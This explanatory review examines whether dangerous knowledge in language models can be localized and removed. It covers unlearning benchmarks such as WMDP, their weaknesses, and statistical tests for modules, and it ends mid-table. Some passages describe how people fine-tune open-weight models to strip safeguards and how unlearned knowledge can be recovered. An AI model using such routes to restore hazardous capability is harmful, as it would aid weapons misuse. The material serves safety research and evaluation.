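# Testing whether dangerous capabilities in AI models are localized enough to remove or isolate

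## What it means for a capability to be localized

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Training on a large part of the public web gives a model broad knowledge, including some hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to delete the hazardous knowledge or confine it to a part of the model that the developer can withhold.

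These proposals assume that the capability in question is localized. A capability is what a model can do with its knowledge and skills together. A region is any chosen set of the model's parts, and a capability is localized if some small region holds it, so that removing that region takes away the capability and little else. Developers design the training process but do not choose what each weight ends up doing, so they have to test whether a capability is localized.

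### Why refusals are not enough

Most developers limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by placing filters around it. Both measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and developers lose that control when they release an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can leave out the filters or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. The paper also describes how a release is permanent. When an update to GPT-4o turned out badly in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads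 a month.

Refusal training also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, as Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, so anyone who removes the refusals can access it. Researchers are therefore interested in changing what the model contains, and there are three main ways to try.

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove specified knowledge. The developer needs a forget set, which is data containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is data on which performance should stay the same. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) adds that the change should carry over to paraphrased questions and take less compute than retraining from scratch. In targeted unlearning, the developer picks a region of the model, then restricts changes to it with a mask, which specifies the weights that may be altered.

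Pruning permanently deletes weights or whole units. In ablation, a similar method used for experiments, researchers switch off a region, usually by setting it to zero, and measure what the model loses.

Isolation confines a capability to a region of the model that the developer can switch off or withhold. Jin and colleagues envision one training run producing both a full model for authorized research and defence users and a public version without that region.

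Whichever method a developer picks, its effect has to survive fine-tuning by other people. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that users can quickly undo unlearning applied after training, while leaving hazardous documents out of the training data holds up better.

### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, simplified a little, one layer does this:

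new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of attention heads that work in parallel, mainly carrying information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and much research places factual recall there. It contains neurons, often thousands per layer. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current list and multiplies a fixed set of output weights by that number. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, call the output weights of neuron *i* its value vector, *v*ᵢ. With *m*ᵢ as the activation of neuron *i*, the MLP's output is the sum *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … over all neurons. On this picture, a fact about ethanol would be stored in the value vectors of the neurons that become active when ethanol comes up.

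Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores all the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and sums their outputs, weighted by score. An expert is an attractive candidate region because a developer can delete its weights from the model file.

A region can be a head, a neuron or an expert, but it can also be a set of individual weights that doesn't follow the boundaries of these components. Boglioni and colleagues deliberately created regions of this second kind. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

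A direction is a different kind of unit, defined in a space with one dimension for each activation in a layer. Each state of the layer is a point in this space. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the activations, and a concept may correspond to how far the point lies along it. Researchers turned to directions because the more obvious units were less useful than they had hoped. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that one representation may extend over several heads or layers.

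### Four claims in one word

To call a model "modular" can mean any of four things:

- Clustering: the weights form groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups.
- Selectivity: some units are active mainly on one subject.
- Storage: certain weights hold a certain fact.
- Separability: someone can remove a region so that the model loses the capability and keeps the rest.

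Only separability is the kind of localization that the safety proposals need. The other claims are often easier to establish, but they do not guarantee separability, because each claim can be true when the next is false.

Clusters in a network's weights need not correspond to separate capabilities. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) defines clusters by the learned weights, without reference to the data or the activations, and compares the result with a null model, a shuffled network that shows how much clustering would arise anyway. Suppose a network that answers questions about chemistry and cookery has eight neurons in two groups of four, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between them. One group processes the first half of each question and the other processes the second half. Any decent clustering algorithm will find the two groups,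 and they reflect a real division of labour. But the work is divided by position in the question, so both groups are used as much for chemistry as for cookery.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how the connections between modules affect specialization. They built networks from two modules of 25 neurons each and showed each module its own handwritten digit. Each module had to recognize its digit and, ideally, pass the other only one bit indicating whether the digit was odd or even. The experimenters set *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. The standard modularity score is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For this layout it is *Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), with a maximum of 0.5. A score of 0.4 means that about one in nine of the possible cross-links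 exists. Even above 0.4, the modules specialized only weakly until the score was close to its maximum, where specialization rose sharply. The networks are tiny, so the result is weak evidence about how specialized the parts of a large language model are. But it shows that a high modularity score doesn't guarantee strong specialization, even when each module has its own input, which favours specialization.

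Selectivity does not imply storage either. Suppose the chemistry-and-cookery network has a neuron that is active on every chemistry question and on nothing else. It only adds the unit, so that the network prints "78 °C" instead of "78". The number comes from other neurons, which also supply oven temperatures. The neuron is therefore perfectly selective for chemistry but stores no chemistry knowledge. Something similar seems to be true of the "knowledge neurons" that researchers had identified in BERT, an early language model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested the idea on GPT-2 and found that these neurons steered information rather than storing facts. In the one layer the study examined closely, 27 neurons had interpretable steering roles, while about 3,040 others held knowledge in a distributed form that was hard to interpret one neuron at a time.

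For removing a capability, the most important step is going from where it is stored to whether it can be separated from others. Consider a network that answers three questions: the boiling point of ethanol, the boiling point of water and the melting point of salt. Each question has its own output, which is right if it receives support of at least 2. Two neurons, P and Q, are active on all three questions. P sends 3 each to the ethanol and water outputs, and Q sends 3 each to the ethanol and salt outputs.

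| What someone deletes | Support for ethanol | Support for water | Support for salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron P | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron Q | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the two weights that lead to the ethanol output | 0 | 3 | 3 |

We know where the ethanol fact is stored, but deleting P alone leaves the ethanol answer intact and destroys the one about water. Deleting both neurons removes the ethanol answer, but also everything else the network could do. This happens because the network stores redundant copies of the fact in units that also hold other knowledge. The more of these copies a developer deletes, the more unrelated knowledge the developer also removes.

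Both occur in real models. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that hold the same fact and may each hold other facts too. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier work by Chang and others, who found that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for one memorized passage as for another. Jin and colleagues found sharing at the scale of whole experts. They looked for experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text, and they warn that setting those experts to zero would severely damage general ability.

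A copy can also stay inactive until another part fails. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer is knocked out during factual recall, another attention layer increases its effect and compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation when single attention heads are knocked out in several models, though it was noisy and incomplete. A deletion may therefore fail because of a part that contributes nothing in the intact model.

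A separable region also need not be a cluster. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) froze a trained classifier and then trained a mask to find the weights that a given sub-task needs. For single classes, it found subsets of weights whose removal sharply cut performance on that class. The method identified these weights by what they do, without needing to examine how they connect.

### A matter of degree, and of units

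The last row of the table shows a clean removal. The ethanol fact is perfectly separable when the units are single weights, though not at all when they are neurons. Real networks rarely reserve a weight for one fact, but whether a capability is localized in them still depends on the choice of units.

A signal can be spread across many neurons and still lie along a single direction in the layer's activations. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and the activation of each one rises by 0.1 whenever the text concerns a certain pathogen. Switching off ten neurons removes only 1% of this signal. But because the activations always rise together in the same proportions, they form a single direction. Subtracting the activations' component along that direction removes the whole signal and leaves the 999 directions at right angles to it unchanged. For an open release, the developer would have to build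 the subtraction into the weights, since a user could remove any extra step added at run time.

Superposition could make it harder to remove one feature without affecting others. According to this hypothesis, a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Deleting one direction therefore also removes part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it. A feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the deleted one keeps 99.5% of its length, but a large model may have a great many such features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still unproven in large language models. They also warn against inferring too much when changing a direction has the intended effect. For instance, a direction that switches refusals on and off need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

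Once the units are chosen, localization is a matter of degree. It depends on how large the region is, how much the target capability declines when the region is removed, and how much other capabilities decline. Hazardous knowledge is better localized if removing 1% of a model's weights lowers its score on a test of that knowledge by 40 points and its scores elsewhere by 1 point than if removing 10% of the weights lowers them by 40 and 8 points. The safety case for removal requires a large drop in the target capability and a small drop in the others, and the developer decides how small.

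### What each intervention needs

Pruning has the strictest requirement, because it relies on whatever separation training happened to produce. The region the developer deletes must contain every copy of the capability, and little else the model does can depend on that region.

Targeted unlearning can work under weaker conditions. It can change weights without zeroing them, so a shared unit can lose one function and keep the others. It needs a region where changes affect the target capability and little else, and that region may not be where the knowledge is stored. Suppose the ethanol network gains a neuron R that is always active and sends −5 to the ethanol output. Support drops from 6 to 1 and the answer disappears, although P and Q are unchanged. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. After planting knowledge in known value vectors, they could unlearn it about as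 well by changing an equal number of other vectors. But if further training moves R's weight from −5 to −4, support rises to 2 and the fact returns. A developer who wants the removal to last therefore has a reason to care where the knowledge is stored, even when unlearning works by changing other weights.

To isolate a capability, the developer makes it separable during training, so it need not already be localized in an ordinary trained model. One method is gradient routing, which controls which weights learn from which data. Boglioni and colleagues lean towards this approach for sensitive material because ordinary models may not store their memories in very localized form. Training must then confine the knowledge to one region of the model and keep general ability from coming to rely on that region.

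## Defining the capability and choosing how to measure it

To find the region of a model that holds a hazardous capability, researchers first have to define the capability with data. The forget set represents what the region should contain, and the retain set represents what it should exclude. Different sets give different regions, so the choice of data determines much of the result.

Suppose a researcher switches off three neurons, one at a time, and records how many points the model loses on each of three tests:

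| Neuron switched off | Making pathogens more dangerous | General virology | Film trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The researcher selects every neuron whose deletion lowers the score on the forget set by at least five times as many points as it lowers the score on the retain set. If the forget set is about making pathogens more dangerous and the retain set is film trivia, this rule selects neurons A and B. If the retain set is general virology instead, it selects only A. If the forget set is general virology and the retain set is film trivia, it selects only B. A researcher who deletes A and B and then tests the model only on film trivia will see no damage, although the model has become worse at virology.

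### The usual proxy for hazardous knowledge

Unlearning research relies heavily on a few ready-made pairs of question sets, one to test forgetting and the other to test retention. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate question sets for the two. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) was one of the two most popular benchmarks.

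*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. A consortium of academics and technical consultants, including staff of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

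The questions are proxies because a public test of how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. The writers asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one component of it. Some questions concern published research on making pathogens more transmissible, a precursor to designing new ones. Some evidence suggests that the proxy works. The writers had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. But the private questions came from the same process and had the same format, so they probably share any weaknesses of the public ones.

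Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, correct for this floor:

corrected score = (raw score − 25) / 75

A raw score of 65.5% becomes 54%, and a raw score of 29.3% becomes about 6%.

For WMDP the correction is too small, because a model can beat 25% without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The paper uses two stricter versions. The first leaves out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second has 1,076 questions and hides the options from the model. The researchers measure the probability the model gives each answer separately, adjust for length, and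 count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

Even with the stricter versions, a model's score can rise without the model knowing more. O'Brien's team trained models on deliberately false text about biological threats to suppress their knowledge of the subject, but their scores often rose. The team suspects that the biology-themed text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

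Multiple-choice tests also don't measure most of what an attacker would need. A model can recognize a correct answer without being able to produce it, order the steps of a plan or help someone whose experiment has failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues add that real assistance may require interpreting images and using software tools. As alternatives, they point to a harder 2025 test by Götting and others, which includes images, and to red-teaming exercises, in which people act out an attack with a model's help.

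Li's team argues that a low score is more informative than a high one, since a model that lacks the knowledge probably can't help. This is reasonable for a model that hasn't been modified, but after unlearning, a low score may only mean that the model no longer processes the question properly. When the team attacked its own unlearned model with optimized prompts, the model produced gibberish.

### The overlap with ordinary science

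The WMDP paper sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. A model should keep general biology, such as what mitochondria do, but not a recipe for smallpox. Expert virology, including techniques for reconstructing viruses, falls between these two levels, and it is what WMDP tests and what unlearning is supposed to remove. Hazardous and ordinary science also overlap most at this middle level. Viral vectors, for instance, are useful in gene therapy. Li's team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

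For biology and cybersecurity, they developed a method called CUT, which trains the model on two kinds of text at once. On hazardous text, it pushes the model's activations towards those of a novice. On retain text, it penalizes any departure from the original activations. The method minimizes

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets how much weight retention gets. Nothing in this formula protects virology unless the retain text contains virology. Li's team had in fact collected general biology papers for the purpose, but CUT worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, since similar text could teach the model the removed knowledge again. They used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

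To check for damage, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 22.9 |

The last row shows that the model also lost everything the MMLU virology questions measure, though the first two rows alone look like the clean removal of a well-localized capability. This loss barely changes the overall average. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a drop of 29.5 points in one of them would lower the average by about half a point. The same thing happened with a larger model, Yi-34B, whose score on computer security fell from 84% to 46% while its MMLU average fell by only 4 points. Two years later it was still common to use WikiText as the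 retain set and MMLU as the check, as Atil and colleagues did.

How much a neighbouring subject suffers depends on the subject. Li's team also used CUT to remove whole school subjects from Zephyr-7B:

| Subject removed | Its own score (%) | Neighbouring subject | Neighbour's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |
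| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |

Removing law also removed almost all of the model's ability in jurisprudence. Removing physics seems to have left mathematics intact, but the model scored only about 10 points above chance in mathematics to begin with, so its score had little room to fall.

Researchers disagree about whether to count such losses as damage. Li and colleagues treat the drop in virology as a failure of precision. O'Brien and colleagues exclude virology from their measure of the biology a model should keep, because they judge that it overlaps too much with WMDP, so their measure would not record the same 30-point drop. Thaker and colleagues point out that when retain questions depend on the removed material, successful unlearning should lower the retain score.

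A model that never learned the target capability can help show how much loss in related subjects to expect from removing it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. The model trained without them was also somewhat worse at predicting text on medicine, chemistry and the environment, although it had seen the articles on those subjects. That loss comes from not knowing biology, so only the loss beyond it counts as damage from a removal method.

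### Questions that belong to both sets

Separate forget and retain sets also leave out questions that real users often ask but that don't clearly belong in either set. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential bioweapon.

The BLUR benchmark tests such overlaps, although most of its questions are cruder than the one about Botox. It draws on four existing benchmarks, including WMDP, and joins each forget question to an unrelated retain question. One prompt combines a question about Euler's theorem in number theory with one about a puzzling result from cutting up cloned norovirus DNA. A model that has lost only the hazardous knowledge should still explain Euler's theorem.

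The score is the share of the original model's answer to the retain question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. On the WMDP questions, a model unlearned by gradient ascent (ordinary training run in reverse on the forget set) scored 0.234 when given the retain question alone and 0.056 when given a forget question with it. With the other four methods, adding the forget question cut the score to between a third and a sixth of its level for the retain question alone. On questions about Harry Potter and other fiction, the score fell by half or slightly more.

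These numbers probably overstate the effect. Hu and colleagues report no such score for the original model on the joined questions, so some of the drop may come simply from having to answer two questions at once. Several of the unlearned models were also already damaged, as shown by the perplexity of their answers, which measures how improbable the text is under the original model. For answers to retain questions alone, perplexity was 1.4 before unlearning and 108 after gradient ascent. The SCRUB method is the most informative case because it raised perplexity only to 2.4, yet its score still fell from 0.334 to 0.104.

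In a second test, which needs no joined questions, Thaker's team replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in WMDP's forget text. The original model generally did slightly better than before, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. But accuracy across MMLU dropped by 28%, to nearly the guessing level, for a model unlearned with RMU, a close relative of CUT that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. BLUR's version of the test, which uses a longer list of hazardous terms, lowered an RMU model's accuracy from about 61% to 50% and had little effect on models unlearned with other methods. RMU seems to have trained the model to fail when certain words appear, rather than removing what it knows about them.

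Methods can also exploit differences between the forget and retain questions that are unrelated to hazard. Thaker and colleagues examined a method that uses a classifier to detect forget questions and then garbles them. The testing software introduces each question with its topic, and the retain topics often contained the word "college", while the WMDP topics did not. The classifier had learned to rely on that word. Without the introduction, its accuracy was only 37%, worse than guessing. A search for a region could go wrong in the same way, by selecting neurons that respond to the style of one set of questions.

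### From knowledge to capability

WMDP tests knowledge, but the safety proposals are about capabilities. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability is likely to be spread more widely across the weights than a single fact, because it combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from several fields. They add that a capability may survive the deletion of the hazardous facts, because the model can rebuild what it lost from harmless knowledge, for example by working out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They conclude that developers will have to keep redefining what to remove as they discover new ways the capability can appear. They also warn that a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to avoid them in the code it writes.

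This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and there is a good reply to it. A capability that needs many components fails if one of them is missing. WMDP relies on this in its questions about the separate parts of a cyberweapon. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole procedure 59% of the time. If unlearning reduces its accuracy on one step to 25%, it completes the procedure only 16% of the time, although its average accuracy over the five steps falls only from 90% to 77%. So a modest drop on a knowledge test can accompany a large drop in capability. The disagreement is over whether the model, or the person using it, can get the missing step some other way.

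One way is to infer it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, imagine a model that has forgotten that a patient called John has diabetes, but still knows that John injects insulin and that insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes. To test whether such related knowledge matters, they invented 12 people with 10 attributes each. For every attribute they wrote a target fact and a related fact. They then trained and unlearned three copies of Llama-2-7B by gradient ascent:

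- The first copy learned both kinds of fact and unlearned only the targets.
- The second learned and unlearned only the targets.
- The third learned both and unlearned both.

The second and third copies both forgot the targets more thoroughly than the first, and the third did so by a considerable margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first copy was reconstructing the targets from the related facts. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because training on related facts could instead have fixed the targets more firmly in the weights. The related facts also followed from the targets, which doesn't guarantee that the targets can be inferred from them. Some inferences are more reliable than others. For example, it is easier to infer that someone uses insulin from the fact that they have diabetes than to infer their address from their taste in restaurants.

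If the conclusion is right, unlearning the related knowledge as well would make forgetting more thorough, but in John's case that knowledge includes the fact that insulin treats diabetes, which any medical model needs. In the experiment, unlearning the targets alone also partly erased the related facts. Wang's team attributes this to the two kinds of fact having similar gradients, meaning that training changes many of the same weights in the same direction for both. Their proposed method pushes the update further to erase more of the related knowledge.

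A model can also get missing knowledge from text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Models trained without hazardous documents did well when they had the abstract. They could still use knowledge they had not been trained on, and a model with a search tool could find the text for itself. The team notes that such a model may add little, because the user could have run the same search. That is less reassuring when the hard part is understanding or applying the text.

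Some targets, such as toxic language, are not knowledge. Atil and colleagues found that an unlearning objective designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxic language by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. The direction in the activations that marked toxic text also changed considerably from layer to layer. Evidence that one kind of target is or isn't localized is therefore weak evidence about another kind.

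### What to fix in advance

Researchers need to record five choices before they see the results, because someone who chooses the tests afterward can make almost any region of the model look cleanly separable.

- Target: the researcher should state whether the target is a set of facts, a task or a behaviour. If it is a task, such as planning an experiment, the tests have to include that task, both with and without reference material. The test questions should come from different sources than the text used to find the region.

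- Near neighbours: these are the subjects most likely to suffer, and the researcher should decide beforehand which of them must survive and how large a loss is acceptable. When biology was the target, Shilov and colleagues used medicine, chemistry and the environment as neighbours. For a narrower target such as pathogen enhancement, textbook virology and vaccine research would be closer and so more demanding.

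- Distant controls: Shilov's team used culture, geography, history and society. These reveal whether the model is broken in general. They can't show that the region is specific to the target, so their scores should stay separate from those of the neighbours.

- Question format: at least one test should require the model to produce an answer without seeing any options. Others should mix hazardous and harmless material in one question, with the original model taking the same test for comparison.

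- Guessing floor: the researcher can measure the real floor by giving a model the options without the question. The number of questions matters too. On a 100-question test with four options, a model that guesses at random will usually score anywhere from about 17% to 33%, so a score of 30% is no sign of remaining knowledge. On 1,520 questions the range narrows to about 23–27%. By that standard, the 29.3% that Zephyr-7B scored on WMDP biology after CUT is above chance, though the longest-answer shortcut alone could account for it.

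## Checking for modules against a null model

Once a researcher has fixed the target and the tests, they need to find a candidate region. One approach is to look for modules, which are groups of units that are strongly connected to each other or that the model often uses together. A module devoted to a hazardous capability would be an obvious one to try removing, although clustering doesn't guarantee that the module can be separated from the rest of the model.

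Community detection algorithms divide almost any network into groups, even one with random links, so the hard part is finding out whether the groups reflect anything about the network. Researchers usually turn the neural network into a graph, divide the graph into groups, score the division, and compare the score with the score from a null model. Most of these methods come from the study of social and biological networks, where researchers have also documented most of the ways they produce misleading results.

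### Turning a neural network into a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. The nodes here are usually neurons, though they can be attention heads or experts. The links can come from three kinds of measurement:

- Weights: the strength of the link between two neurons is the size of the weight that connects them, ignoring its sign. This needs no data. In a transformer, however, neurons in different layers communicate through the list of numbers that all layers share, so the researcher has to calculate how closely one neuron's output weights match another's input weights.
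- Co-activation: two neurons get a strong link if they are often active on the same text.
- Shared attribution: attribution methods estimate how much each unit contributed to a particular output. Two units get a strong link if they are often important on the same prompts.

These graphs can differ because two neurons with no connection between them can be active together if both respond to chemistry. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, mention that the brain's network of physical connections also differs from its network of correlated activity, possibly because one fixed anatomy supports many functions. Anyone who reports a module therefore has to specify the kind of link.

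### Scoring a division

The best-known score is modularity, *Q*. A node's degree is the number of links it has. For each group, let *l* be the number of links inside the group and *d* the total degree of its nodes, and let *m* be the number of links in the whole network. Then

*Q* = sum over groups of [ *l*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ]

The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share that would lie there by chance under a null model called the configuration model, which is built by cutting every link in half and rejoining the halves at random. Each node keeps its degree, or number of links, but is linked to random partners. The group holds *d* of the 2*m* halves, so a random link has both ends in the group with a probability of about (*d*/2*m*)². Without the second term, any group containing a few very well-connected nodes would look like a module.

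Two triangles joined by one link form a network with 7 links. Each triangle has 3 links inside it and a total degree of 7. If each triangle is a group, *Q* is 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. If all six nodes are in one group, *Q* is 0. When links have different strengths, as in a neural network, sums of link strengths replace the counts.

The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how much of each group's connection leads out of the group:

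n-cut = sum over groups of (links leaving the group / *d*)

*Community detection in networks* (Fortunato and Hric, 2016) calls the fraction for a single group its conductance. For the two triangles, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. A lower n-cut is better, but a single group containing everything has an n-cut of zero, so the researcher has to choose the number of groups beforehand. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups.

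Trying every possible division would take far too long, so researchers use shortcuts. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes spectral clustering, a shortcut for finding a division with a low n-cut. This method first builds a matrix called the normalized Laplacian from the links and degrees. The *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each node *k* coordinates, which tend to place strongly linked nodes close together. A standard method for grouping nearby points then produces *k* groups. Because this solves an easier version of the original problem, the division is usually good but not necessarily the best.

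### High scores without modules

Random networks can have high modularity scores. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. If we divided the nodes into seven equal groups without looking at the links, each group would have about 8 links inside it. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that the best division typically has about 36 links inside each group, which gives a *Q* of about 0.5. This is above the rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.3 or 0.4 for real modules, even though the links are random.

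The null model inside the formula doesn't prevent this, because it gives the score expected for a division fixed in advance, while the algorithm uses the links to choose the best division it can find. A fair test compares that division's score with the score of the best division the same search finds in a randomized network.

Chance alone can produce especially high scores in sparse networks. For a network with *S* nodes and an average of *c* links per node, Guimerà's team approximates the best score as (1 − 2/√*S*)(2/*c*)^(2/3). For 200 nodes, this is 0.54 with four links per node and 0.18 with twenty. Researchers often keep only the strongest links in a graph to make it manageable, which raises the score that chance alone would produce.

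Trees score even higher. A tree is a network without loops, such as a family tree that records one parent per person. It has only enough links to stay connected, so it contains no dense groups. Yet in *Communities and bottlenecks*, Bagrow (2012) calculated a *Q* of about 0.91 for a regular tree in which the root has 11 branches and each later node splits into ten, down to the fourth generation. The score is high because only a single link connects each main branch to the rest. A high *Q* is therefore no evidence of a tightly knit group. That isn't necessarily a problem for someone who wants to remove a region, since isolation is arguably more useful than density for that purpose.

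Layers have a similar effect in neural networks. Suppose a network has 12 layers of equal size, and every neuron connects equally to every neuron in the next layer. Nobody would call this network modular. If it is cut into three blocks of four consecutive layers, nine of the 11 sets of links between neighbouring layers lie inside a block. That is a share of 0.818, compared with 0.335 under the configuration model, and *Q* is the difference, 0.48. The configuration model's share is so low because the model allows links that the architecture rules out, such as those between layer 1 and layer 12. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) points out that few real networks satisfy the assumption that a link can go anywhere.

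A higher *Q* also does not show that one model is more modular than another, because the maximum *Q* depends on the network's size and the number of groups. Two groups can never score above 0.5, which was the ceiling for the small two-module networks described earlier, and *k* equal groups can never score above 1 − 1/*k*. Good and colleagues show that the best score tends towards 1 as a sparse network gains more modules. They cite a web graph with 118 million nodes and a *Q* of at least 0.984, and suggest that such values may show only that the graph is very unlike a random one.

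### What a shuffle test can establish

To account for both layers and search, Filan's team shuffled the weights within each layer of the trained network, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this 50 times. Shuffling preserves the layers and the distribution of weights, including the number of zeros. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled networks, its layers and weight distribution alone do not explain the difference.

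The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. If *r* of *n* shuffled networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

The ones are added because the real network counts as one of the possible arrangements. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, however clustered the network is. That is below the customary threshold of 0.05 for a single test. A researcher who tests 20 layers and wants to keep the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 0.05 should require 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each layer, which takes at least 399 shuffles.

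The Z-score, which Filan's team also calculated, is the number of standard deviations between the real network's n-cut and the shuffled average. It can distinguish a small difference from a large one relative to the spread of the shuffles, but it doesn't measure how clustered the network is. Suppose the shuffled n-cuts average 10.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the real n-cut is 9.95. The Z-score is −5, which sounds decisive, although the real n-cut is only 0.5% below the shuffled average. Shuffled versions of a large network often have very similar n-cuts, so researchers should report the n-cuts as well as the Z-score.

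A more common mistake is to treat a significant score as evidence for each of the groups. Suppose 1,000 neurons are linked at random, except for one tightly linked group of 30. That group may raise the best *Q* above that of every shuffle, so the test correctly rejects the null model. But the best division puts all 1,000 neurons into perhaps a dozen groups, all but one of them accidental. If an accidental group contains several neurons that respond to virology, the significant score is not evidence that this group is a real module.

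Testing the groups one at a time is better. Bagrow used a test that takes the member with the fewest links into its group and calculates the probability that it would have that many if its links were random. The group passes if this probability is below 5%. In a network of 133,319 mathematicians linked to their doctoral advisers, a popular algorithm found a division with a *Q* of 0.95, but only about 2.4% of its groups passed. The main branches of Bagrow's regular trees all passed. Passing rules out one explanation for a group, that it arose from random links with the same degrees, and the trees passed because they are too orderly to have arisen that way.

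### How a small module disappears

Hazardous knowledge is probably a small part of what a model knows, so safety researchers should worry most about a failure that affects small groups. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) illustrates this failure with a ring of 30 cliques, which are groups in which every node has a link to every other. Each clique has five nodes and 10 internal links, and a single link joins it to each of its two neighbours. The network therefore has 30 × 10 + 30 = 330 links. Each clique has a total degree of 22, counting two for each internal link and one for each of the two links that leave it.

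| Division | Links inside each group | Degree of each group | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 single cliques | 10 | 22 | 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] = 0.876 |
| 15 pairs of neighbours | 21 | 44 | 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] = 0.888 |

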